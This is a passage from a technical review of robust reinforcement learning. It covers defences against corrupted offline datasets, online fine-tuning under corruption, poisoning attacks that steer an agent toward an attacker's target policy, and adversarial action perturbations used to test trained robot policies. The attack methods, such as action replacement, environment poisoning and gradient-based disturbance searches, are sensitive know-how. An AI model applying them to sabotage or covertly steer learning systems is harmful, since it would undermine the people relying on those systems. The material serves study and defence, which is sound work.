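With ordinary diffusion training, the detector worked at first and then overfitted to the corrupted samples. Training at high noise levels largely prevented this. With a detection threshold of 0.05, too few steps were counted as clean to train the second model properly, and at 0.5 too many corrupted steps were counted as clean. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 worked about equally well.

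When states were randomly corrupted, repairing the data with ADG raised the average score over twelve datasets from 24.9 to 37.4 for IQL, from 24.7 to 40.2 for Robust IQL and from 45.0 to 58.3 for the Decision Transformer. The gain for Robust Decision Transformer was smaller, from 51.9 to 57.8. None of these tests corrupted actions alone or next states alone. However, ADG works on whole trajectories, so repairing a state also repairs the previous step's next state.

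### A different policy loss or optimiser

*CAWR* (Corruption-Averse Advantage-Weighted Regression; Hu, 2025) changes how IQL copies actions, which Robust IQL leaves alone. It replaces the squared error in the policy loss with a loss that grows more slowly for distant actions. The options are absolute error, a Huber loss and two new functions, Skew and Flat, whose slopes shrink towards zero far from the policy's action. CAWR also samples actions with a high estimated advantage more often when it trains the policy.

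The earlier torque example shows why this might help against false actions. Suppose 70% of the records near a state hold a torque of 0.2, 30% hold a false −0.4, and the value estimates don't distinguish between them. A policy trained with squared error learns the mean, 0.02. With absolute error it learns the median, 0.2, so the false actions have no effect. The sampling rule could do harm under corrupted rewards, because a large false reward raises the estimated advantage of an action and the policy would then train on that action more often.

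Neither effect has been tested, because "corruption" in Hu's paper means poor actions that the data-collecting agent took. The main experiments add no noise to the data. On Hopper's medium dataset, CAWR with absolute error and one of the sampling rules scored 85.5, compared with 61.1 without the sampling. These figures are the best scores at any point in training, which overstates the performance of a method with unstable results. With the Flat loss, scores on the same dataset ranged from 30.1 to 96.0 depending on the sampling rule.

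Sharpness-aware minimisation leaves every loss as it is and changes how the network's parameters $\theta$ move. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* starts from the hypothesis that corrupted data create sharp minima, places where the loss is low but rises steeply if the parameters change slightly. Each update has two steps. The optimiser first moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest,

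$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\rVert_2},$$

and computes the gradient at that worse point. It then returns to the original parameters and applies that gradient. The result favours flat regions, where small changes in the parameters do little harm.

The method applies this update only to $V$. On HalfCheetah with random false states, that raised Robust IQL's average from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying it only to the policy or only to the Q-networks lowered the average. The main results, over the three tasks and three seeds, are:

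| Learner and attack | False states: before → after | False states, actions and rewards: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, random | 34.7 → 46.1 | 34.2 → 42.7 |
| IQL, adversarial | 31.1 → 43.8 | 13.8 → 28.2 |
| Robust IQL, random | 33.5 → 39.3 | 34.4 → 39.7 |
| Robust IQL, adversarial | 43.2 → 50.4 | 33.2 → 29.7 |

With the new optimiser, IQL improved in all 12 settings, but most of its gain under the adversarial mixture comes from Hopper, where its score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a spread of 27.9. Robust IQL got worse in four of its 12 settings, including two of the three adversarial mixtures. The optimiser therefore looks more useful for plain IQL than for Robust IQL. The value of $\rho$ varied by task and type of attack.

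### Four false elements at once

The fullest test of mixed corruption is in the TRACER paper, which corrupts states, actions, rewards and next states at a rate of 30% each. The table gives the scores under random corruption first, then under adversarial corruption.

| Learner | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 1.7 / 0.9 | −0.1 / −0.2 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.7 |
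| CQL | 14.3 / 5.6 | 0.6 / 4.2 | 3.2 / 0.1 | 4.7 |
| UWMSG | 8.3 / 3.1 | 4.4 / 4.2 | 12.2 / 10.4 | 7.1 |
| MSG | 10.0 / 3.6 | −0.2 / 3.8 | 15.8 / 12.1 | 7.5 |
| IQL | 24.8 / 11.1 | 12.4 / 16.6 | 25.3 / 19.6 | 18.3 |
| Robust IQL | 29.9 / 17.9 | 17.4 / 9.2 | 22.5 / 24.7 | 20.3 |
| TRACER | 33.0 / 19.7 | 23.6 / 17.2 | 28.8 / 24.8 | 24.5 |

Under mixed corruption, BC averages 16.0, only about 6 points below its average of 22.1 under single corruptions. TRACER averages about 60 under single corruptions and Robust IQL about 58, but mixing corruptions removes most of their advantage over BC's simple copying.

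TRACER has the highest score in every setting, but its lead is uncertain on Hopper, where standard errors reach 10 points for Robust IQL and 7 for TRACER. On the other two tasks, its average lead over Robust IQL is 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. Robust IQL's lead of 2 points over plain IQL is smaller than its standard error.

The same paper tests random mixed corruption on medium-expert data. TRACER scores 47.0 on Walker2d and 55.5 on Hopper, compared with 23.6 and 3.9 for Robust IQL. But the comparison leaves out BC, which scored 106.2 on Walker2d's medium-expert data with false states and 89.5 with false actions in Yang and colleagues' tests. BC might well have beaten TRACER there. On two AntMaze datasets with a corruption rate of 20%, TRACER succeeded about 7% of the time, while IQL and Robust IQL never succeeded. TRACER also beat both in a simulated lane-keeping task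 for cars.

### How much the share of altered transitions explains

Corrupting each element at a rate of 30% alters about 76% of transitions, compared with 30% when only one element is corrupted. If that larger share explained the whole drop in scores, lowering it should restore them. The TRACER paper varies the rate for random corruption on Hopper. The third column, calculated for this report, gives the share of transitions whose reward and next state are both intact. The Q-targets for these transitions are correct except for errors in the value estimate.

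| Rate per element | Transitions altered | True Q-targets | Robust IQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 43.9 | 79.6 |
| 20% | 59% | 64% | 55.9 | 64.0 |
| 30% | 76% | 49% | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| 40% | 87% | 36% | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| 50% | 94% | 25% | 15.6 | 19.7 |

Under mixed corruption, with 34% of transitions altered, TRACER scores 79.6, slightly above its average of 72.8 for the four single corruptions on Hopper. Mixing itself does not seem to lower its score, but the comparison favours the mixed result because only 10% of next states are corrupted, against 30% when they are corrupted alone.

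The share of altered transitions can't be the whole explanation. In the sharpness-aware paper, adding random false actions and rewards to false states raises that share from 30% to about 66%, yet the average scores of IQL and Robust IQL hardly change. This mixture leaves the next states intact, so which elements are false must matter too.

A comparison with each learner's worst single element, averaged over the three tasks, narrows down the cause:

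| Learner and attack | Worst single element | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, random | 18.6 (next states) | 20.8 |
| Robust IQL, random | 39.4 (states) | 23.3 |
| TRACER, random | 43.2 (states) | 28.5 |
| IQL, adversarial | 9.3 (next states) | 15.7 |
| Robust IQL, adversarial | 52.2 (states) | 17.3 |
| TRACER, adversarial | 53.8 (next states) | 20.6 |

Plain IQL does no worse under mixed corruption than with false next states alone, so the false next states can explain its failure. Robust IQL and TRACER tolerate each single corruption much better but fail when the corruptions are combined.

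A plausible reason is that the Huber loss protects the value estimates as long as most targets are correct, and at a corruption rate of 30% only 49% are. Both learners also lose more than half their Hopper score between rates of 20% and 30%, where the share of correct targets falls below one half. Adversarial mixing should be especially harmful, because reversed rewards and low-value next states mostly push the targets in the same direction.

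This explanation is an inference from the shares, and the sharp drop comes from one task and only four seeds. A direct test would corrupt 30% of rewards and 30% of next states, first in the same transitions and then in transitions drawn independently for each. Both datasets would contain the same amount of noise, but 70% of targets would be true in the first and 49% in the second.

### Three elements in the same steps

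The mixed test in *ADG* is milder by design, because it corrupts the state, action and reward of the same 30% of steps. These are the averages over the three full locomotion datasets:

| Learner | Random: before → after repair | Adversarial: before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.3 → 25.5 | 0.3 → 26.9 |
| IQL | 20.8 → 31.5 | 41.0 → 53.3 |
| Robust IQL | 18.8 → 33.9 | 31.4 → 44.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 44.0 → 49.9 | 48.6 → 55.2 |
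| Robust Decision Transformer | 45.3 → 48.5 | 52.5 → 56.3 |

Without repair, IQL scores the same under random corruption as in the TRACER test, although 70% of the steps here are intact. When the trajectories are split into transitions, a Q-target is correct only if the next step's state is also intact, so only 49% of the Q-targets are correct in each test. The matching scores fit the explanation above, but they are weak support for it because the two tests used different code and training.

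The sequence models clearly outperform the other learners before repair. Repair brings plain IQL close to them under adversarial corruption, but they keep most of their lead under random corruption. Random corruption does more harm than adversarial corruption to every learner except CQL, which already scores too low to lose much. The large random rewards are a likely cause.

Robust Decision Transformer has a small lead over the plain version on these datasets. On the three robot-hand tasks with 1% of the data, which version scores higher before repair depends on the attack. Under random mixed corruption, Robust Decision Transformer leads on all three. On the nail-hammering task, it scores 113.1, against 26.3 for the plain version and 43.3 for the plain version after repair. Under adversarial mixed corruption, the plain version leads on all three, by 75.1 to 62.5 on the nail-hammering task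 and by 54.5 to 4.7 on another. However, in Xu and colleagues' adversarial mixed tests on the kitchen and robot-hand tasks, Robust Decision Transformer scored roughly twice as much as the plain version and Robust IQL. It is therefore uncertain whether Robust Decision Transformer has an advantage under adversarial mixed corruption when data is limited.

### What the ablations point to

IQL fails almost completely under mixed corruption when its policy maximises $Q$, and the TRACER results show a similar pattern across complete methods. EDAC, CQL, MSG and UWMSG, which train the policy to maximise value estimates, average between 0.7 and 7.5. BC, IQL, Robust IQL and TRACER, which copy recorded actions, average between 16.0 and 24.5. Copying limits the damage because it keeps the policy near actions in the log even when the value estimates are useless.

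Yang and colleagues found that removing the Huber loss from Robust IQL did more harm under mixed corruption on Walker2d and Hopper than removing the normalisation or the quantile. They attribute this to the Huber loss's effect on false next states. Their mixed tests used corruption rates of 10% and 20%, where at least 64% of the Q-targets are true, so the result may not hold at 30%.

TRACER's closest ablation adds return distributions to Robust IQL but leaves out the reconstruction networks. The full method did better on Walker2d under random mixed corruption, so the distributions alone don't explain TRACER's lead. In Robust Decision Transformer, weighting by prediction error contributed most, but no single safeguard did as well as all three together.

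### Choosing a defence

Random errors in a large dataset's actions need little defence, and EDAC has the highest average score even though it has no defence against corruption. When the errors are adversarial, TRACER and Robust IQL have the best scores. With little data, Robust Decision Transformer is the better choice.

Robust IQL has the strongest evidence as a defence against false next states. It needs half as much compute to train as TRACER, which performs no better. If the log is still in its original order and the recorded states are correct, copying each next state from the following record removes the problem without a special algorithm.

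When whole trajectories contain false states, the sequence models perform best, and ADG improves them further. ADG also suits users who must keep an existing learner, because it changes only the dataset.

When several elements are corrupted at rates of 10% to 20% each, TRACER has the best results, though only on Hopper. At 30%, its advantage over copying is small, and a sequence model trained on repaired data looks more promising. However, that model was tested on data with more intact steps, and *ADG* does not include TRACER among its learners. Running both methods on the same corrupted trajectories, with separate draws for each element, would show which works better.

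When the data comes mostly from experts, behaviour cloning (BC) should be the first method to try, because a defence that scores below it makes worse use of the data than simply copying the logged actions.

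## Corruption while the agent learns online

Unlike an offline learner, an agent that keeps learning online can collect new records to correct its false values, but those values also determine which records it collects. If corruption makes a poor action look good, the agent tries it, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. A good action that looks poor is harder to correct, because the agent stops choosing it and gathers no new evidence in its favour. The agent also stops reaching the states that the good action led to, so it no longer updates its values for those states. False next states probably lower most values, so their effects should be harder to unlearn than those of random errors in stored actions.

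He et al. corrupt both the offline log and the online buffer but leave the interaction itself clean. They train IQL or Robust IQL for 2 million steps on medium-replay data, then let the agent learn online for another million. During online learning, half of each training batch comes from the log and half from the buffer, so at the default corruption rates of 30% offline and 50% online, about 40% of the transitions in a batch are corrupted.

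### A frozen policy and a new one

The obvious way to continue is to keep training the pretrained policy. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can destroy useful behaviour early on, for instance because the new data differ from the log. Their method, PEX, freezes the pretrained policy and adds a second one that can learn. Each step of practice works like this:

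1. Both policies propose an action for the current state.
2. The Q-network estimates the value of each proposal.
3. The agent picks proposal $i$ with probability
$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha)}{\exp(Q(s,a_1)/\alpha) + \exp(Q(s,a_2)/\alpha)}.$$
4. Training updates the Q-network and the new policy, using both old and new data.

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the agent prefers the proposal with the higher value. At $1/\alpha = 3$, the agent picks the better of two proposals 95% of the time when their values differ by 1, and 57% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

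Corrupted data weakens this scheme because it was used to train both the Q-network that scores the proposed actions and the frozen policy, which keeps proposing actions throughout the online phase.

### Rare bad actions

He and colleagues argue that corruption makes the policy heavy-tailed, meaning it gives small probabilities to many poor actions. They think heavy-tailed Q-targets cause this through the weights that IQL gives to recorded actions. They measure the tails by excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution. On Hopper, it was about 0.3 for IQL's policy after training on clean data and much higher after training on corrupted data. Robust IQL's policy had heavier tails than plain IQL's.

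The problem doesn't show up in deterministic offline tests, but an exploring agent also samples the rare actions. Across 12 settings, ordinary fine-tuning raised plain IQL's average score from 44.5 to 50.3 but lowered Robust IQL's from 58.4 to 54.9, which is consistent with this explanation.

A small grid world shows how corruption affects exploration. The agent can move in eight directions towards a goal, and random noise corrupts half of the states in its log. According to conference slides by He and colleagues, the agent's path length was 18.4 with clean data, 27.6 with corrupted data, and 20.4 with corrupted data and the correction described next.

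That correction turns PEX into RPEX (Robust Policy Expansion). It uses inverse probability weighting, a statistical technique that gives rare cases more weight. For each proposed action, RPEX computes

$$w_i = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{Q(s,a_i) - V(s)}{\pi_i(a_i \mid s)},\, -10{,}000,\, 100\right).$$

The weight is negative if the action looks worse than average, and strongly negative if the policy also rarely chooses it. RPEX then changes step 3 of PEX so that $P(i)$ is proportional to

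$$\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha) + \kappa w_i,$$

with $\kappa = 0.1$ in the main tests. The derivation in the paper's appendix leads to a different rule, $\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha + \kappa w_i)$, with the weight inside the exponential.

The difference matters to anyone reimplementing the method. Suppose $V(s) = 10$, and one policy proposes an action worth 9.5 with probability density 0.01, while the other proposes an action worth 10.2 with density 0.5. PEX picks the worse action 11% of the time. The derived rule picks it about 0.1% of the time, but would pick it 10% of the time if the worse action's density were also 0.5, so the rule mainly penalizes actions that are both rare and poor. Under the printed rule, the exponentials are in the trillions and the weight has no effect. For values near zero, the printed rule can give a negative probability. The code must therefore rescale the values first or use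 another form of the rule.

The benefit seems to come from the penalty. He and colleagues removed it on Walker2d by raising the lower clipping limit to 0, which left only the bonus for rare actions that look good. Final scores fell from 92.2 to 62.1 with false next states and from 118.9 to 62.7 with false actions. Both final scores are below those before fine-tuning, although the spreads were around 40.

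RPEX is hard to combine with diffusion policies because it needs the exact probability of each action. It also benefits from a stochastic policy. Deterministic policies did better on corrupted data offline, but online they explore only through small added noise, and He et al. found that using them can lower the final score.

### False actions and false next states

The table gives average scores over five seeds for agents that start from Robust IQL. "Direct" means the pretrained policy simply keeps training.

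| Task | Corrupted element | Before | Direct | PEX | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Actions | 43.5 | 49.9 | 70.2 | 77.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Next states | 42.0 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 44.4 |
| Walker2d | Actions | 85.9 | 48.8 | 109.2 | 118.9 |
| Walker2d | Next states | 80.0 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| Hopper | Actions | 75.9 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 112.6 |
| Hopper | Next states | 44.6 | 54.2 | 51.0 | 55.2 |

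With false actions, RPEX gains 35 points on average, 12 more than PEX. With false next states, it gains 8 points, less than 2 more than direct training. On HalfCheetah, its score rises from 43.5 to 77.8 with false actions but only from 42.0 to 44.4 with false next states.

The gap between false actions and false next states follows the offline pattern, since only false next states corrupt the Q-targets, and half of the new transitions contain one. He and colleagues also attribute the small gains to errors in the targets. A sound value function matters even more online than offline. When RPEX starts from plain IQL, its average rises only from 17.6 to 18.3 with false next states, but from 67.0 to 93.9 with false actions.

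The "before" scores come from a rerun by He and colleagues of Yang and colleagues' code. With false next states, Robust IQL averaged 55.5 in the rerun and 57.6 in the original tests, so a separate group has largely reproduced that result.

Across all four corrupted elements, RPEX averages 75.2 and PEX 66.6. With false states, the hardest case, RPEX averages 42.0, slightly below its starting score of 43.4, while PEX drops to 30.8. On two large AntMaze tasks with milder corruption, RPEX improves from 25.0 to 36.0 with false states, while PEX falls to 23.4. With false next states, RPEX gains only 4 points.

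Varying the online corruption on Walker2d separates its effect from that of the corrupted log. With false next states in the log but clean online data, RPEX reaches 98.9, so the standard online corruption lowers its score by about 7 points. When online corruption has a rate of 30% and a scale of 2, RPEX falls to 77.8 and PEX to 37.6. With false actions, however, both methods do better with online corruption than without it, and RPEX scores 118.9 rather than 102.5. The noise may help by spreading the recorded actions more widely, but chance could also explain a difference of this size over five seeds.

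Choosing RPEX's settings requires knowing which element is corrupted, because the method uses extra updates for corrupted actions and a different policy loss for corrupted states. However, He and colleagues kept $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ fixed for RPEX in the main tests, while for the competing methods they tried several settings in every test and reported the best result.

### More updates per step

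Online learners often train several times on each new piece of experience to learn faster. He et al. found that these extra updates helped when actions were corrupted but slightly lowered performance when any other element was corrupted. They therefore use four updates per step for action corruption and one for everything else. They argue that the policy update resembles supervised learning, which can average out noisy action labels given enough gradient steps. With corrupted next states, extra updates would repeat errors in the targets.

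A further test on Walker2d gave the extra updates only to the value functions. The score with false next states hardly changed (92.2 to 92.6), but its spread grew from 1.4 to 10.0. With false actions, the score fell from 118.9 to 96.7. The 118.9 score is labelled "one update", but it matches the main result for four updates to the last decimal, so the test probably compared four updates for both the policy and the value functions with four for the value functions alone. In that case, the policy's own extra updates produce much of the gain, which fits the explanation.

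### Adversarial and mixed corruption online

In both the adversarial and the mixed tests by He and colleagues, RPEX did better than PEX and direct training. They ran these tests only on Hopper, with three seeds, and report the results in a chart.

Both tests start from a log with random errors in the next states. In the adversarial test, an attacker then uses an EDAC surrogate to choose false next states for the online buffer, making two gradient updates with a step size of 0.1. If the search starts at the true state and each update has a fixed length, the false state can differ from the true one by at most 0.2 standard deviations in any dimension, which is a fifth of the permitted change. The attack may therefore be much weaker than one would expect from its nominal scale of 1.

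The mixed test corrupts both rewards and next states online. The published description fits either a separate 50% draw for each or one shared draw. With separate draws, only a quarter of the online targets are true, and slightly under half of all targets in a training batch. With a shared draw, 60% of the targets in a batch are true. The difference may matter because the Huber loss seemed to fail offline when about half the targets were corrupted.

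Neither test includes adversarial actions, so it is unknown whether RPEX's large gains against random action errors would survive errors chosen to do harm.

### Steering an agent by replacing its actions

All of this corruption happens at random times. An attacker who watches the agent can instead choose when to make changes, and may then need relatively few to teach the agent a policy of the attacker's choice, called the target policy.

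In Liu and Lai's attack, the attacker replaces some of the agent's chosen actions with other legal ones, and the agent attributes each outcome to the action it chose. Liu and Lai define the attacker's cost as the number of replaced actions and its loss as the number of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy.

Suppose a machine has three buttons that pay 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on average, and an attacker wants the agent to press the middle one. Whenever the agent presses the first button, the attacker presses the third instead, so the agent concludes that the first button pays 0.2. The attacker never interferes with the middle button, which now looks best. As the agent settles on it, the attacker intervenes less and less often.

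The same trick cannot teach the agent to prefer the third button, because no replacement pays less than 0.2. In general, the target policy's action must be better than the worst available action in every state. Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest such difference in value. The attack leaves the target action alone and replaces any other choice with the worst action with probability $\alpha$, or with the target action otherwise. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the temperature in PEX.) Every departure then seems to cost the agent at least $\alpha\Delta_{\min}$. A learner's regret is the total reward it loses, compared with the best policy, while it learns. If the regret over $T$ steps is at most $R(T)$, then

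$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \frac{R(T)}{\alpha\,\Delta_{\min}}.$$

In the button example, $\Delta_{\min}$ is 0.3 and the attacker can set $\alpha = 1$. If the agent's regret over a million steps is 300, it departs from the target at most 1,000 times on average, or on 0.1% of the steps. A more efficient learner has lower regret, so the attacker can steer it with less corruption.

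This attacker needs to identify the worst action, which Liu and Lai's black-box version, LCB-H, learns from observation. In episodes of $H$ steps, LCB-H replaces an unwanted action with the one that appears worst with probability $1/H$, and otherwise with the target action. It selects the apparent worst action using a lower confidence bound on each action's value, which leads it to test actions it has little data on. Because the probability of choosing the apparent worst action is low, most of each episode follows the target policy, which keeps the attacker's value estimates stable.

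Liu and Lai tested both versions of the attack on a ring of ten positions with five possible moves, against three learning algorithms. The black-box attack did nearly as well as the informed one, and the number of steps it corrupted grew roughly with the logarithm of the total number of steps. For runs of this length, the experiment is more persuasive than the guarantee, because with ten states, five actions and ten-step episodes, the proved limit on how many steps the black-box attack corrupts exceeds the 10 billion steps in the experiment.

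The proofs cover only problems small enough to list every state and action. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on a similar attack for continuous problems.

### Steering an agent by changing its environment

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes either the rewards or the real transition probabilities. The attacker knows the original environment but not the agent's learning algorithm, and looks for the smallest change that makes the target policy better than every other policy by a chosen margin.

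Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the target policy with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With nine states and two actions, this takes nine comparisons, while checking every other policy would take 511. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so checking them all would be impractical.

One of their examples is a chain of four states in which the agent can move left or right, and the attacker wants it always to move right. By changing only the dynamics, the attacker can make left moves lead more often to the worst state and leave right moves unchanged, so the agent learns to avoid moving left. This attack fails if all states are about equally rewarding, because it then matters little where a move leads. On the chain, the dynamics attack was impossible for margins above 0.85, whereas changing the rewards always worked.

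An attacker who leaves the target actions unaltered has to intervene only when the online learner departs from them, so the average corruption per step shrinks as the agent learns. Altering the target actions as well can require a smaller change to the environment, but the attacker then has to intervene at nearly every step.

In a longer version of the work, Rakhsha and colleagues combine both kinds of change. Let $C_r$ be the price of changing a reward by 1 and $C_p$ the price per unit of change in the transition probabilities. Redirecting an action from a state of value $v$ to the worst state, of value $v_{\min}$, is cheaper than lowering its reward when

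$$\gamma\, C_r\,(v - v_{\min}) > 2\,C_p.$$

The factor of 2 arises because one probability falls while another rises. In the simulations, $C_r = 3$, $C_p = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so changing the dynamics has a lower attack cost than changing the rewards once the two values differ by more than about 0.67. The combined attack could have a much lower cost than either attack alone.

The longer paper also tests a Q-learning agent that never stops exploring. How often the agent departs from the target and the attacker's average cost both level off instead of shrinking towards zero.

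### Limits and defences

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when every reward the agent sees must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only actions or only rewards and leaves the target actions alone cannot make the agent learn some target policies. For instance, an action that leads to a state with much higher future rewards may stay attractive even if its immediate reward appears to be 0.

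An attacker who controls both actions and rewards can teach the agent any policy without knowing the environment. Whenever the agent chooses an unwanted action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and reports a reward of 0. In the button example, this would teach the agent to prefer even the worst button, because the other two would seem to give no reward. The total corruption needed grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. No attack can succeed with substantially less against every efficient learner, because the robust algorithm BARBAR-RL withstands smaller amounts.

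There seems to be less research on defences than on attacks. The overview in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites more than a dozen works on attacks against reinforcement learning but only three on defences.

Liu and Lai's attack depends on the agent logging the action it chose. If the agent logged the executed action instead, it would credit the 0.2 to the third button. This does not help against altered dynamics, where the agent's record of its action is already correct. To detect altered dynamics, a tester could repeat the same actions in a trusted copy of the environment and compare the outcomes. For either attack, the test should measure both the agent's return and how often it follows the suspected target policy.

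## Testing a trained policy against disturbed actions

False records no longer affect a policy once training has ended, but motors can still fail to carry out its commands. A run-time test disturbs the executed action and measures how much return the policy loses.

### Two action-robust decision processes

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor define two forms of disturbance in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In both, the agent proposes an action $a$, an adversary proposes $\bar a$, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's influence. In the probabilistic process (PR-MDP), the adversary's action sometimes replaces the agent's:

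$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha,\\ \bar a & \text{with probability } \alpha. \end{cases}$$

In the noisy process (NR-MDP), the robot executes a blend of the two at every step:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a.$$

The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return against the worst possible adversary.

As in the earlier torque example, suppose that an executed torque $x$ between −1 and 1 is worth $5-(x-0.5)^2$, and that the agent chooses the best torque, 0.5. The most harmful replacement is −1, which loses 2.25. A torque drawn uniformly from the whole range loses 0.58 on average. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the expected losses per step are:

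| Process | Random $\bar a$ | Adversarial $\bar a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.058 | 0.225 |
| Blend | 0.006 | 0.023 |

The adversary does about four times as much harm as random disturbances, under both replacement and blending. Replacement does ten times as much harm as blending at the same $\alpha$, so values of $\alpha$ are not comparable between the two.

The agent's best response also differs between the two attacks. Against the blend, it can choose a torque of 0.556, which keeps the executed torque between 0.4 and 0.6 and lowers the worst loss from 0.023 to 0.01. No choice of torque helps against replacement in the current step, so the agent's only defense is to stay in states where one bad action does little damage.

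Tessler and colleagues associate replacement with abrupt forces, such as a sudden push. They associate the blend with a constant opposing force or an error in the robot's assumed mass, since a heavier robot moves as if something were pushing against it. The blend with $\bar a = 0$ also describes a motor that has lost 10% of its strength.

The agents and adversaries trained together, using a variant of the online method DDPG. Both versions beat plain DDPG on most MuJoCo tasks, even without disturbances. But the action tests replaced the agent's actions with random ones, so they don't measure performance against an adversary. The replacement version also did worse than plain DDPG at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

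Nie, Fu and colleagues found a much larger loss of reward in undisturbed tests in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. The better of the two versions scored 705 on the four-legged Ant and 1,461 on HalfCheetah, while TD3, a successor to DDPG, scored 5,548 and 9,745.

### How attackers compute a disturbance

An attacker with access to the policy and a value function can use projected gradient descent, as in the attacks on datasets, but at every step while the policy runs. The search looks for a disturbance $\delta$, added to the action, that lowers $Q(s,a+\delta)$ while every component stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Nie and colleagues follow the sign of the gradient for 15 to 20 updates, with the step size set so that the search can just reach the limit from zero. (Their printed formula adds the gradient term instead of subtracting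 it, which would raise the value.)

An ordinary $Q$ assumes that nothing disturbs the agent after the current step. The attacker may therefore miss a mild push that prepares a fall at the next one. A second value function corrects this by assuming that the attack continues:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\big]\Big].$$

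The table gives the returns of ordinary TD3 policies under different disturbances with the same limit.

| Task and limit $\varepsilon$ | None | Uniform noise | Full size, random signs | Lowest $Q$ | Lowest $Q_{\text{adv}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.2 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |
| Walker2d, 0.2 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
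| Hopper, 0.2 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |

The random-sign column separates the effect of a disturbance's size from that of its direction, like the control suggested earlier for corrupted datasets. On Ant, using the full size lowers the return by 791 more than uniform noise does. Choosing a harmful direction lowers it by another 1,221, and allowing for later attacks lowers it by a further 2,716. Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attack.

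Another option is to train the adversary as a reinforcement learning agent. It observes the state, chooses $\delta$ and receives the negative of the policy's reward, with the fixed policy as part of its environment. The adversary can learn attacks that unfold over many steps, but training it takes many extra episodes. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies this method to humanoid robots. Its adversary disturbs the policy's actions, the gains of the joint controllers and the joint torques, and a smoothness penalty keeps the disturbances realistic.

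An attacker who can't inspect the networks can try different disturbances and keep those that lower the return. The main study of offline-trained robots, described below, uses this kind of search.

### Budgets for one step and for a period

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each step separately. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compares such a limit with a budget $B$ shared over $H$ steps. The attacker with the per-step limit is allowed $b = B/H$ at each step, so that the totals are equal. If $B = 3$ and $H = 5$, that attacker can change the action by 0.6 at every step, while the attacker with the shared budget can use all 3 at the most vulnerable step.

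At each step, the attacker with the shared budget does the following:

1. Run a copy of the agent and its environment to the end of the period.
2. Use gradients to find a harmful change for every step in that run.
3. Shrink the changes until their total size fits the remaining budget.
4. Apply the first change, deduct its size from the budget and plan again.

On Lunar Lander, only the shared-budget attack lowered returns when $B$ was 3 and $H$ was 5. At $B = 5$ both attacks lowered returns, but the shared-budget attack lowered them much more. The gap narrowed at larger budgets as both attacks neared the maximum damage they could do. The shared-budget attack was also generally more harmful on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker.

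In the printed algorithm, the copy advances with the agent's undisturbed actions, so the advantage comes from timing. $Q_{\text{adv}}$ also accounts for how several disturbances combine. The attacker needs the policy network and a simulator of the environment. If the disturbance represents a physical fault, a shared budget also needs a cap per step, because a motor can't deliver unlimited torque at once.

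### Legged robots with faulty joints

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) tested whether offline-trained policies withstand faulty motors. They trained policies on D4RL's expert data with three offline methods, BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL. BCQ restricts the policy to actions like those in the data, and TD3+BC adds a penalty to TD3 for choosing actions that differ from them. For comparison, they trained PPO, SAC and TD3 online.

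The fault changes the strength of each joint:

$$a' = a + \delta \odot a.$$

The vector $\delta$ has one entry per joint and stays constant throughout an episode. Its entries lie between −0.3 and 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and between −0.5 and 0.5 for Ant. An entry of −0.3 means the motor delivers 70% of the commanded torque. For random faults, $\delta$ is sampled uniformly. For adversarial faults, a search method called differential evolution looks for the $\delta$ that lowers the return most.

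The search starts with 45 random candidates for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant. In each of 30 generations, it forms new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to the best so far and mixing the result with an old candidate. The new candidate replaces the old one if it lowers the average return at least as much. The search tries 1,350 to 3,600 new candidates per policy but needs no gradients.

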